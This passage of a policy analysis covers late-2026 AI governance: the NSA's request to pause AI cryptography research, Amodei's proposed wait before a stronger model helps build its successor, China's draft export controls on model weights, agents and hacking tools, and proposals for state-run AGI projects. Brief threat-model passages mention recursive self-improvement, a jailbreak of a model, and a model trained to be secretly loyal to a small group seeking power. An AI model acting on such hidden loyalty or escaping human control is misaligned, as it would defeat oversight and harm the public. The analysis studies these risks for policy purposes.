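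The joint statement did not mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also cited Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Altman was more accommodating the next day, saying on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

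*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, December 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, made the same point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The companies' experience supports this argument. If two of them found weaknesses independently within a few months, another group with similar models could probably do so too.

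Officials have a better argument about theft. VandeHei reports that some of them fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause would prevent a Chinese laboratory from stealing results that American companies hadn't yet produced, though it wouldn't delay the laboratory's own discoveries. Its value therefore depends largely on how well American companies can keep their results secret. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect model weights better, which suggests that the officials' concern is reasonable.

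The pause also harms defenders, who need to know how serious the weaknesses are and which systems to replace first. One of Reuters' sources said it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. A rival that needed the full 90 days to catch up could still do so before most of its targets had changed their encryption.

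Withholding the methods while the research continues under tight security therefore seems easier to justify than stopping the research. It keeps instructions away from attackers while organisations replace their systems, and it lets the companies keep looking for more weaknesses. The NSA's reported alternative of a small coordinated team is similar, if the team is large enough to do the work.

### Why a result is harder to control than a model

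The June order restricted who could use two models, regardless of purpose. The NSA's request concerned one subject and applied to the companies' own researchers, including American citizens, whichever model they used. It covered only some work on that subject. On 30 November, during its reported pause, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption standards. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, and the company says the weaknesses it is withholding are unrelated to that work.

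Limiting network traffic can slow the theft of a 2.8-terabyte weights file, but a mathematical method may fit on a few pages, and a researcher can memorise the main idea. When the NSA urged organisations on 2 December to change their encryption, it also revealed to foreign mathematicians that there was probably something to find. Officials accepted this because defenders would not have acted without the warning. Such a method need not stay secret forever, because it loses most of its value to an attacker once organisations have replaced the weak systems and the old messages no longer matter.

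The NSA is considering stricter rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the agency would see any significant finding first, according to Reuters. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances would be especially awkward for laboratories with many foreign researchers. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work. The government could do little of this under export law, which does not cover published information or fundamental research. The power to classify private research is a separate legal matter.

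Controls on results also tend to lead to controls on models, because a customer with a good enough research agent can look for the same weaknesses. The NSA's proposals include limits on what commercial users can do, and Anthropic and OpenAI are already strengthening safeguards against helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards will probably block some legitimate work, because a bank's security team checking whether its encryption is safe asks much the same questions as an attacker. No such safeguard binds users of open-weight models.

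### A proposed wait before a model helps build the next one

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a limit on research inside AI companies. He called for slower progress in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside each company. Amodei would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

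The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor without human guidance. Export controls and release reviews do not address this, because a company can do it without selling anything or sending a file abroad. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving future ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

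A 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because the company could go on using its older model in the meantime. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, and the next model takes longer than the wait to develop, then:

delay = wait × (1 − 1/s)

If a new model makes research one and a half times as fast, a 90-day wait delays research by 30 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by about five. If the new model triples the speed, the 90-day wait delays research by 60 days. The limit is therefore mild while AI gives modest help and becomes stricter as self-improvement speeds up, which suits the rule's purpose. At the extreme, if each model built its successor, there could be only about four to six new models a year.

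Such a rule would be difficult to write and enforce. A company could train a series of slightly better models and argue that none was "much stronger" than the last. Regulators would have to separate research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, and an agent that fixes a bug in training software does both. Evaluators inside the company could inspect records of which models its staff used and for what, but somebody would still have to judge the difficult cases. If the wait applied only to the developer, the company could release the model, and its customers, including rival laboratories, could use it for the research that its own staff could not do.

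Some critics want much more. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States would probably need an international agreement.

Sacks, by contrast, argued in September that AI companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Axios reported that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies get the government to write rules in their favour (*AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

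Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that Sacks is right about permission. But a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by one that does not, and Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would impose the same wait on all of them. The charge of regulatory capture also doesn't fit a required wait well, because the wait would hold back the leading companies most, and a small company without a much stronger model would have nothing to delay. The charge fits the audits and risk assessments better, since a large company can absorb their fixed costs more easily than a new competitor can.

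## China's draft controls on model weights and agents

China's government has also begun to control what its AI companies send abroad. In Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. They also ordered companies to start registering exports of these technologies without waiting for the final catalogue.

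A Chinese company may not export a prohibited technology and needs a licence to export a restricted one. It can freely export technology that the catalogue does not list. The ministries want to prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. The 17 technologies outside AI concern biomedicine and solar power.

### The talks before the draft

Officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account run by China's state broadcaster. Officials' talks with AI companies became widely known on 7 July, when Reuters reported that the two sides had discussed restricting exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank.

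The ideas under discussion went further than the October draft. Officials considered simple licences for weaker models, close monitoring of stronger ones, and tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. According to RANE's summary of the Reuters report, *China: Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), they also considered limiting the funding of AI start-ups and making it a national security offence to steal or leak a company's model technology. The most drastic option would have kept the most capable future models inside China.

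That possibility worried people who build products on Chinese models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, from a newsletter for AI practitioners, did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but it warned readers not to keep assuming that every new one would be released worldwide at once with downloadable weights. It also advised them to keep a backup supplier. Chinese laboratories seemed less worried, and their leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. The Asia Society thought the laboratories might be too confident.

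Chinese companies raised concerns privately. Two lawyers who joined the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian, a state media outlet, that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries to follow the industry's progress, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' suggestions. They said companies were now more interested in clearer practical guidance. Chinese companies are unlikely to complain in state media, but the draft supports the lawyers' account. Announcement No. 48 contains no penalties for distillation and no limits on funding, and the proposed ban on exporting large models applies only to those trained on the most sensitive data.

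### What companies must do now

The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) invited comments on the draft until 15 November 2026 but set no date for the final catalogue, which may differ from the draft. The July 2025 revision took effect on the day it was published, under the ministry's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), so companies may get little time to adjust to the final catalogue.

The duty to register has applied since 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

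- transfers ownership of it to someone abroad;
- licenses technology held in China for use abroad;
- lets a foreign party become the owner or actual controller of technology held in China;
- exports it in any other way for which the ministry has demanded registration.

Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They enter the names of both parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal on a ministry website. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October also count.

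Registration is much lighter than a licence, because the announcement does not require a company to wait for approval. According to Yuyuan Tantian, two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, registered, then published models and licensed them abroad within a week. But the last item on the list lets officials widen the duty by notice, without writing a new rule, somewhat like the American is-informed letter.

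The item on foreign owners fits a case that Beijing had already handled by other means. Chinese regulators blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* took this as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive. A buyer of such a company gets its code, weights and staff without anyone having to send a file abroad.

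### Which models the draft covers

The draft would restrict a large model if its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if its abilities rank among the world's top ten. BIS chose the same compute threshold in January 2025. The other two tests cover some models below that threshold.

The parameter test matters most for models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 60 billion are active at a time, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training takes:

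6 × (6 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about a ninth of the American rule's compute threshold, so the rule would not have controlled the weights even if they had been closed. The Chinese draft would restrict the same model because of its size, if officials count all its parameters. At least two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, exceed the draft's parameter threshold. TMTPost's (钛媒体) *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* reports that Qwen 3.8 has 3.5 trillion parameters.

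Size is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of ability. A developer could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters, or train a smaller model on better data. The top-ten test would cover such a model if it was good enough. The test also adjusts as technology advances, unlike a threshold set at a fixed number of operations.

A control based on rankings has its own problems, though. Models rank differently on different tests, and a company that sells five versions of one model could fill half of the top ten. AKE's *China* (2026), a risk consultancy's briefing, reports that evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third among model families on several combined benchmarks, but it might rank lower if they counted every version separately. A developer would not know its model's rank until it had finished training. The model could also drop out of the top ten, and so out of this part of the control, if a competitor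 released a better one. Rankings also don't measure danger, because ten models will always be in the top ten whether or not they are dangerous.

The draft also prohibits exporting a model of any size that was trained on China's "core data", and restricts exporting one trained on "important data". Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a wider and less sensitive category, and regions and industries draw up their own lists of it.

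Such a rule makes technical sense because models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them to a user who asks in the right way. Neither American control accounted for this. The rule will be hard to enforce, however, because an inspector usually cannot tell from the weights what data a model was trained on and would have to rely on the developer's records.

### Agents and hacking tools

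The Chinese draft would restrict agent technology that passes set benchmarks in planning, tool use and coordination (dividing work among several agents). A good research agent needs all three, so this control comes closer to covering automated research capability than a threshold for training compute does. The United States has never had a separate export control for agents.

The draft also prohibits exporting agent technology designed specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, the defence industry or core government work. Yuyuan Tantian explains that officials decide how strictly to control a technology based on its use and the customer it serves. A general office agent would presumably stay in the restricted class if a power company bought it, whereas an agent built to run the national grid would be in the prohibited class. The grid agent might reveal how Chinese systems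 work, even if a foreign buyer wanted it for a harmless purpose.

Benchmarks for agents are difficult to apply because the same software may pass a planning test with a strong model and fail with a weak one. If a company exports only the software and its customer adds a strong model that anyone can download, somebody has to decide which combination to test.

The draft has separate entries for hacking technology. It prohibits exporting technology for generating malicious code with AI and altering it to avoid detection, and it restricts exports of AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit. The stricter treatment of malicious code makes sense because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities but have little use for tools that automatically produce malware.

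The larger problem is that general models can do both. By July, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, according to RANE. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that anyone could download the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, while the draft was open for comment. The ministry's spokesperson explained these entries without saying whether they cover a general model with such skills. If they do, the ban on malicious-code technology could stop Chinese laboratories from publishing their best models. That would contradict the ministry's support for open source, so officials more likely mean tools built for the purpose.

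The remaining AI entries include technology for designing AI chips, and for the fast connections between chips in large computing clusters.

### Remote use and local copies

The ministry distinguishes between using a model and holding it. In a question-and-answer statement published by CCTV News (央视新闻), *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), its spokesperson said that the main test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Under that test, a company exports a restricted model if it installs the model on computers abroad, but not if it only offers the model there through an API, app, website or online software service.

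Suppose a Malaysian bank wants to use a restricted Chinese model. If its staff use the model through an API, with the weights in China, the developer needs no licence. If the bank wants the weights on its own servers, the developer must apply for one. If the model runs for the bank in the developer's own cloud in Malaysia, that is also an export, because the weights have left China. But the ministry would allow an automatic licence in this case, because the developer still controls the weights and the risk is easier to manage.

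This is close to BIS's older position on remote software and the opposite of the one Lutnick took in June 2026. The Chinese ministry also exempted one kind of local copy, the "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device. A phone maker could therefore ship a small model's weights abroad on its phones, even though the weights of the full model, which officials most want to control, are restricted.

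As a result, a foreign laboratory could keep using a restricted Chinese model for research over the internet without anyone applying for an export licence, though the Chinese developer could still cut off its access. This is a sensible compromise for a government that wants its companies to earn money abroad. They can sell access to the model without handing over its weights, although customers could still distil the model from its answers.

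The spokesperson's answer covers only large models in the restricted class. It does not settle whether a company could sell remote access to a model trained on core data, or to an agent built for the defence industry. Even if no files moved abroad, the model could reveal sensitive data in its answers. The spokesperson's reasoning about remote use would seem to apply to restricted agents too, but the spokesperson did not mention them.

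It is also unclear how the controls would apply to models trained outside China. According to the Asia Society, Chinese companies still train their leading models largely on foreign chips that they access through partners abroad. If a company trains a model in Malaysia and sells the weights in Brazil, the weights may never have been in China. The methods and code probably came from China, so officials could treat those as the export. But they have not claimed control over the weights on that basis, whereas in 2025 BIS claimed control over the weights of models that foreigners trained on American chips.

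### Publishing a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, and wants to publish the weights. The model exceeds the parameter threshold, so it is in the restricted class regardless of its training compute. If the company used core data, the model is in the prohibited class and the company should not publish it.

If the company used no sensitive data, it has to decide, while the temporary rules last, whether publication is an export that it must register. An open licence lets people abroad use technology held in China, so it seems to fall under the second item on the ministry's list. The registration form requires the recipient, the destination and the value of the deal, which doesn't suit a public release that is free and open to everyone. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered anyway. Another company would be wise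 to do the same, and their experience suggests that it could then publish quickly.

After the revised catalogue takes effect, the ministries would not control technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes. Read literally, this exemption would not cover the company's first release of a model's weights, because the weights are not yet public, even if the company has published every detail of the architecture. The exemption would cover later transfers of the published weights. For example, a cloud company that downloads them and installs them in Brazil would not be exporting controlled technology.

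The ministry offered a different concession for the first release. Its spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", so a company could in most cases export as soon as it had filed. The company would still need a licence.

The spokesperson did not say whether officials could refuse or delay an automatic licence for a model they considered dangerous, which is the most important open question in the draft. China's 2004 Foreign Trade Law also provided for automatic licences, for goods, and required officials to grant them to anyone who applied in time. If officials have to approve every application under the draft, the control is mostly a way of collecting information. If they can refuse, they could block a leading open model on the day its developer wants to release it.

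It is unclear whether a model would qualify as open source if its weights are published under a licence that restricts commercial use, as some developers' are. The spokesperson used the Chinese term for "open source", which people often apply to any model with downloadable weights. The spokesperson also didn't say whether a model trained on important data could get an automatic licence, or how much private training would turn a published model into a new one. BIS set a numerical threshold for such training in 2025.

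The draft would create much the same odd incentive as the American rule. The developer would have to apply for an ordinary licence to give this model to one Malaysian bank, but would need only an automatic licence to give it to the whole world, including that bank.

### The Chinese draft beside the American controls

| | US rule of January 2025 | US directive of June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
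|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Weights of closed models | Two named Anthropic models | Technology for large models, agents, chips and computing clusters |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ training operations, with an exemption for models no larger in compute than the best open one | None | For models: 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters, a top-ten ranking or sensitive training data |
| Remote access | Free | Needed a licence for every foreign person | Free for restricted large models |
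| Published weights | Exempt | Not affected, as both models were closed | Exempt if already public; automatic licence for a first release |
| Agents | No separate control | No separate control, but agents could not run on the two models | Restricted above set benchmarks; prohibited for defence, critical infrastructure and core government |

Yuyuan Tantian argues that Washington sorts countries into friends and rivals, while Beijing applies objective technical standards to everyone. This is partly fair, since the American rule gave 18 allies better terms and neither supporters nor critics of the Chinese draft have pointed to a list of favoured or hostile countries in it. But the ministry has promised members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, easier exports for joint projects and technology sharing. Officials also haven't said who compiles the ranking of the world's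 ten best models, which makes it less objective than the commentary suggests.

### Beijing's reasons and other readings

The ministry calls the revision routine and says it does not target any country. Officials have revised the catalogue many times since 2001, but seldom on this scale. In July 2025 they added one technology, for making battery materials, and removed three, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). This time they are adding 40 at once and making companies register exports before the revision is final.

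The ministry justifies the AI entries mainly on safety grounds. The spokesperson warned that attackers could use AI-written malware against infrastructure, defence and core government systems, that the technology could do harm if non-state actors or malicious organisations obtained it, and that AI must stay under human control. They also noted that other major economies control such technologies. These reasons fit the hacking entries well but the thresholds for large models less well, because a hostile group could download a dangerous model once its developer had obtained an automatic licence and published it.

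Chinese commentators have given other reasons. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China used to rely on importing technology but now also exports it, and needs to prevent its core technologies from leaking. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the catalogue would help China find and stop particular transfers that threaten national security, and gain more say over international rules. So state media openly present the catalogue as a tool in the competition over technology.

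Foreign observers mostly agree about the US-China rivalry but disagree about what Beijing intends. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described the draft as the latest step to limit transfers of tools that China considers vital in its rivalry with Washington. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so. She thought a cut-off would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese industry, because these foreign users had come to depend on cheap Chinese models.

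*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) anticipated much of this two months before the draft appeared. President Xi Jinping had praised open source in a speech that July, and Webster pointed out that Xi had also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Some people concluded from the praise that China would keep publishing models whatever the risk, but Webster thought the government knew that the two aims could conflict, insisted on both, and had not yet decided how to balance them.

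The draft fits Webster's account best. Automatic licences protect open releases for now, while registration lets officials see who is exporting what and gives them a procedure they could tighten later. Thorbecke's reading is also plausible, although the ability to cut off supply may be a by-product of the system rather than its purpose. Rivalry with Washington explains the entries on chips and clusters better than it explains the generous treatment of open models, which American companies can also download.

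The releases by DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai in October suggest that officials were not yet trying to keep strong models in China. But all three came while the draft was still open for comment, when a refusal would have alarmed the companies the ministry was consulting. If a developer registered a leading model and then held it back, or if an automatic licence took months, that would be much better evidence of a change in policy.

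## Proposals for classified or state-run AI projects

The American and Chinese export controls leave private companies to build AI models. Since 2024, several writers and one official US commission have proposed that the American government take a direct part in building them. Some want it to own the models and keep the research secret. In early December 2026, the United States had no known project of this kind. It had a large programme that uses companies' models for science, and its defence secretary had threatened to force one company to supply a model on the military's terms.

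Most proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can, or superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than people. The proposals predict that research agents will speed up the last steps toward such systems by automating AI research, so whoever ran the project would also decide who could use the most capable agents.

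### Four degrees of state control

The proposals range from ordinary contracts to full state ownership.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who may use the research agents | What researchers may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and security rules | The company, with copies on secure systems for government use | The company, its customers and the agencies that pay | Whatever the company allows, except classified contract work |
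| Compelled priority or access | The company, but officials can demand supply | The government first, then other customers | Whatever the company allows, since an order to supply does not make research secret |
| Merged public-private project | A group of companies under government security | Project staff and defence agencies, with commercial users later | Little, apart from older models |
| Full state ownership | The state | Whoever the state admits | Whatever officials release |

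Contracts of the mildest kind already exist, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic could not see directly how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. A developer that supplies a model this way loses the monitoring it has when customers use its own servers.

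Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the government would probably not need to own AI companies. It could meet most of its national security goals by combining smaller powers, such as vetting staff, setting security standards and overseeing what companies release. The companies would remain private, but their managers might have few important decisions left to make.

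The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in November 2024. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, a reference to the secret wartime project that built the atomic bomb. The Commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, for the things they need. If a chip maker can deliver 12,000 chips this quarter and has orders for 8,000 from the project and 10,000 from a private laboratory, the rating means that the project gets all 8,000 and the laboratory gets the remaining 4,000. The recommendation did not mention who would hold the weights or whether the results would be secret.

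In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so the researchers would not have to become government employees. The government would keep control of military uses, and companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner also expected developers to keep publishing models a couple of years behind the best.

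He presented this mainly as a forecast that the project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. Officials have become much more involved in AI since then, as he predicted. But so far they have acted through letters, reviews and requests to individual companies, which is closer to what Cheng and Katzke expected.

Rising training costs would reduce the number of AGI developers, but not necessarily to one. Forethought, a research organisation, studies the effects of advanced AI. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can each take half the revenue and still cover their costs. This is a reason to doubt that a merger is inevitable, as some people think, because training will become too expensive for more than one developer.

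Full state ownership has a few open supporters. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to oligarchs. Some Republicans have supported a milder idea, that the federal government should own shares in AI companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked this as nationalisation by people who used to call their opponents socialists. When the government acquired about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in 2025, it did not take a seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI company would bring in money if the company did well, but it would not give officials the weights or any say over who uses them.

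Several governments could also own a project together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, and one of its papers, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought published the series unfinished and did not plan to continue this line of research.

### Better security and fewer outside checks

Aschenbrenner's main argument for a government project is security. If China's intelligence services made stealing the weights their first priority, he thinks a private company probably couldn't stop them, and that only the government could provide the vetting, constant monitoring of staff, secure rooms and armed protection for data centres that would be needed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and protect such a programme, states that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost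 certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, a company could lose its lead over China in a single theft.

Forethought agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and with more effort. A very large project could even be easier to infiltrate than several small ones, because larger projects have more employees and buildings. The government could also protect several companies without merging them, or require them to meet high security standards at their own expense.

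This reply is persuasive unless the government has too few skilled people to protect more than one developer. Money can buy more armed guards and secure buildings, but experts who can stop a foreign intelligence service are scarce. Even so, protecting three or four companies seems manageable. The security argument therefore supports strict rules and government help more clearly than it supports a merger.

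Secrecy also excludes outsiders who might notice a mistake. Competing companies examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and sometimes win customers by being more reliable. In the dispute over Fable 5, for example, a researcher at another company found the jailbreak, and outside experts could question how serious it was. In a classified project, only people with clearances could have done either, and their careers might have depended on the project.

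Supporters of a merger answer that competition also makes developers careless. Aschenbrenner thinks some companies would rush through the most dangerous stage to stay ahead, while a single project could use part of its lead to solve safety problems. Each additional project is also another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of four projects has an independent 2 per cent chance of building a catastrophically flawed model. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

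1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078, or about 8 per cent

If four projects each have a 2 per cent chance of failure, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 8 per cent. Merging them into one equally careful project would reduce this to 2 per cent. If secrecy and weak criticism raised the merged project's chance of failure to 8 per cent, the merger would achieve nothing. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but the calculation shows that having fewer projects is not enough to justify a merger. Its supporters also need a reason to expect that a secret project would examine its own work well.

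Regulation could reduce the race between companies while leaving them separate. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation would be fast enough once agents automate AI research and the situation changes every week. That is a fair worry about ordinary rule-making, but the June order shows that officials can act within hours under existing law. The June decision was a poor one, and putting the laboratories under one management would not have made it better.

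### A longer lead and the reaction of rivals

A merged project could combine the chips of all its members. Suppose three equal companies merge, and each had been doubling its computing power every year. The new project immediately has three times as much as each company had, which puts it ahead of their old schedule by:

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 years

This gain comes only once. If clearances, procurement rules and the loss of competition halved the project's rate of progress, it would lose six months of progress every year and use up the gain in a little over three years. The gain might be smaller, because chips in data centres far from each other are difficult to use for a single training run.

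China could respond by merging its own laboratories. Forethought points out that the American lead would then stay the same, or shrink if China centralised more efficiently. A longer lead would make it safer for the United States to slow down at a critical moment, but politicians who had justified the project as a race against China might find it harder to slow down.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a more serious objection. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others, so if the United States openly tried to become that country, its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it first. Rivals could easily find the project's data centres by satellite, then sabotage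 them or attack them directly. The paper argues that this threat could deter any country from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, much as the fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

They also fear that a race would make governments accept far too much risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Officials who believed that a rival was about to gain permanent control of the world might accept a greater than one-in-ten chance of losing control of their own AI.

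Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the Commission's plan as a desert compound to which the government would send chips under emergency powers. The Commission proposed contracts and priority orders, not a compound, so part of their criticism applies to a more extreme plan than the official one. But the Commission did call for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, and Chinese officials might take that language as seriously as they would the construction of a compound.

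Their nuclear examples support their case less than they suggest. They recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed striking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the United States did not attack, even though its rival was much weaker. China would have still more reason to hesitate before attacking data centres in a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is more plausible. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities without starting a war.

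The argument also applies to private companies. If the Chinese government expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power, it has a reason to sabotage any American developer that gets close. A declared state project would still increase the risk of sabotage, because it would remove doubt about its purpose and put more of the computing power in one place.

Aschenbrenner would have the United States offset the threat by offering to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries that gave up their own programmes and accepted safety rules. It would also promise not to use the technology to attack them. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. The offer's weakness is that other countries would have to trust the United States just as they were losing the power to hold it to its promises. Close allies might accept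 those terms, but China probably wouldn't.

A secure project would also have trouble finding staff. Hendrycks and his co-authors observe that a large share of the top researchers are Chinese nationals. The government normally gives clearances only to US citizens, so strict rules would exclude many of the people who made American laboratories successful, and some would take their knowledge to a competitor abroad. Relaxing the rules to keep them would weaken the main argument for creating the project.

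### Public authority and concentrated power

Aschenbrenner compares a chief executive in sole charge of superintelligence to one with "the nuclear button". Democracies put their armies under elected governments, and he argues that the same courts, laws and legislators should control superintelligence, which he regards as the most powerful weapon ever built. In his view, company boards are a poor substitute because AI labs' special governance arrangements collapsed at their first test.

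Forethought agrees that a powerful company is dangerous but considers a single project more dangerous. A merger would join the strongest AI to the strongest state and remove the competitors who could expose wrongdoing or offer an alternative. With only one developer, a small group could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to it. The group could also keep the best agents for itself, because no rival would force it to sell them. At the extreme, Forethought fears a coup and a permanent dictatorship.

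One of Aschenbrenner's own footnotes strengthens this objection. He points out that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the staff's cooperation, since agents would already do most of the staff's work. The same is true of a president or a general. Aschenbrenner relies partly on soldiers and officials being able to refuse illegal orders, and that protection weakens when AI systems carry out the orders instead.

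Congress could impose other checks. Aschenbrenner suggests requiring the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, and notes that most of Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the original Manhattan Project. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. The project would have to give several companies models almost as good as its best, and the companies would adapt them and compete to sell access. If companies stayed separate instead of joining a central project, the leader could be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. In either case, many users would have access to research agents, though these would always be somewhat weaker than the best.

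These arrangements would help, but a government could cancel them. Companies that need to sell access to survive will do so without being required to, but a monopoly will open its models only as long as someone forces it to. Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralisation is probably harmful overall because of this concentration of power. It thinks that how well either system is run matters more than the number of projects.

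*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 R Street Institute commentary by Adam Thierer, makes a broader case against state control. Thierer argues that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management or public ownership, always justified by safety, security, jobs and sharing wealth. The pattern is real, but it doesn't show that state control would be wrong for AI, since governments kept control of nuclear weapons and few people regret it. Ackerman, on the other side, distrusts oligarchs with a weapon of mass destruction but doesn't explain why the officials who took it over would use it better.

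### Secrecy and compulsion under existing law

A president could create much of a secret AI project by contract, if Congress funded it and the companies agreed. The president would have much weaker legal tools against a company that refused.

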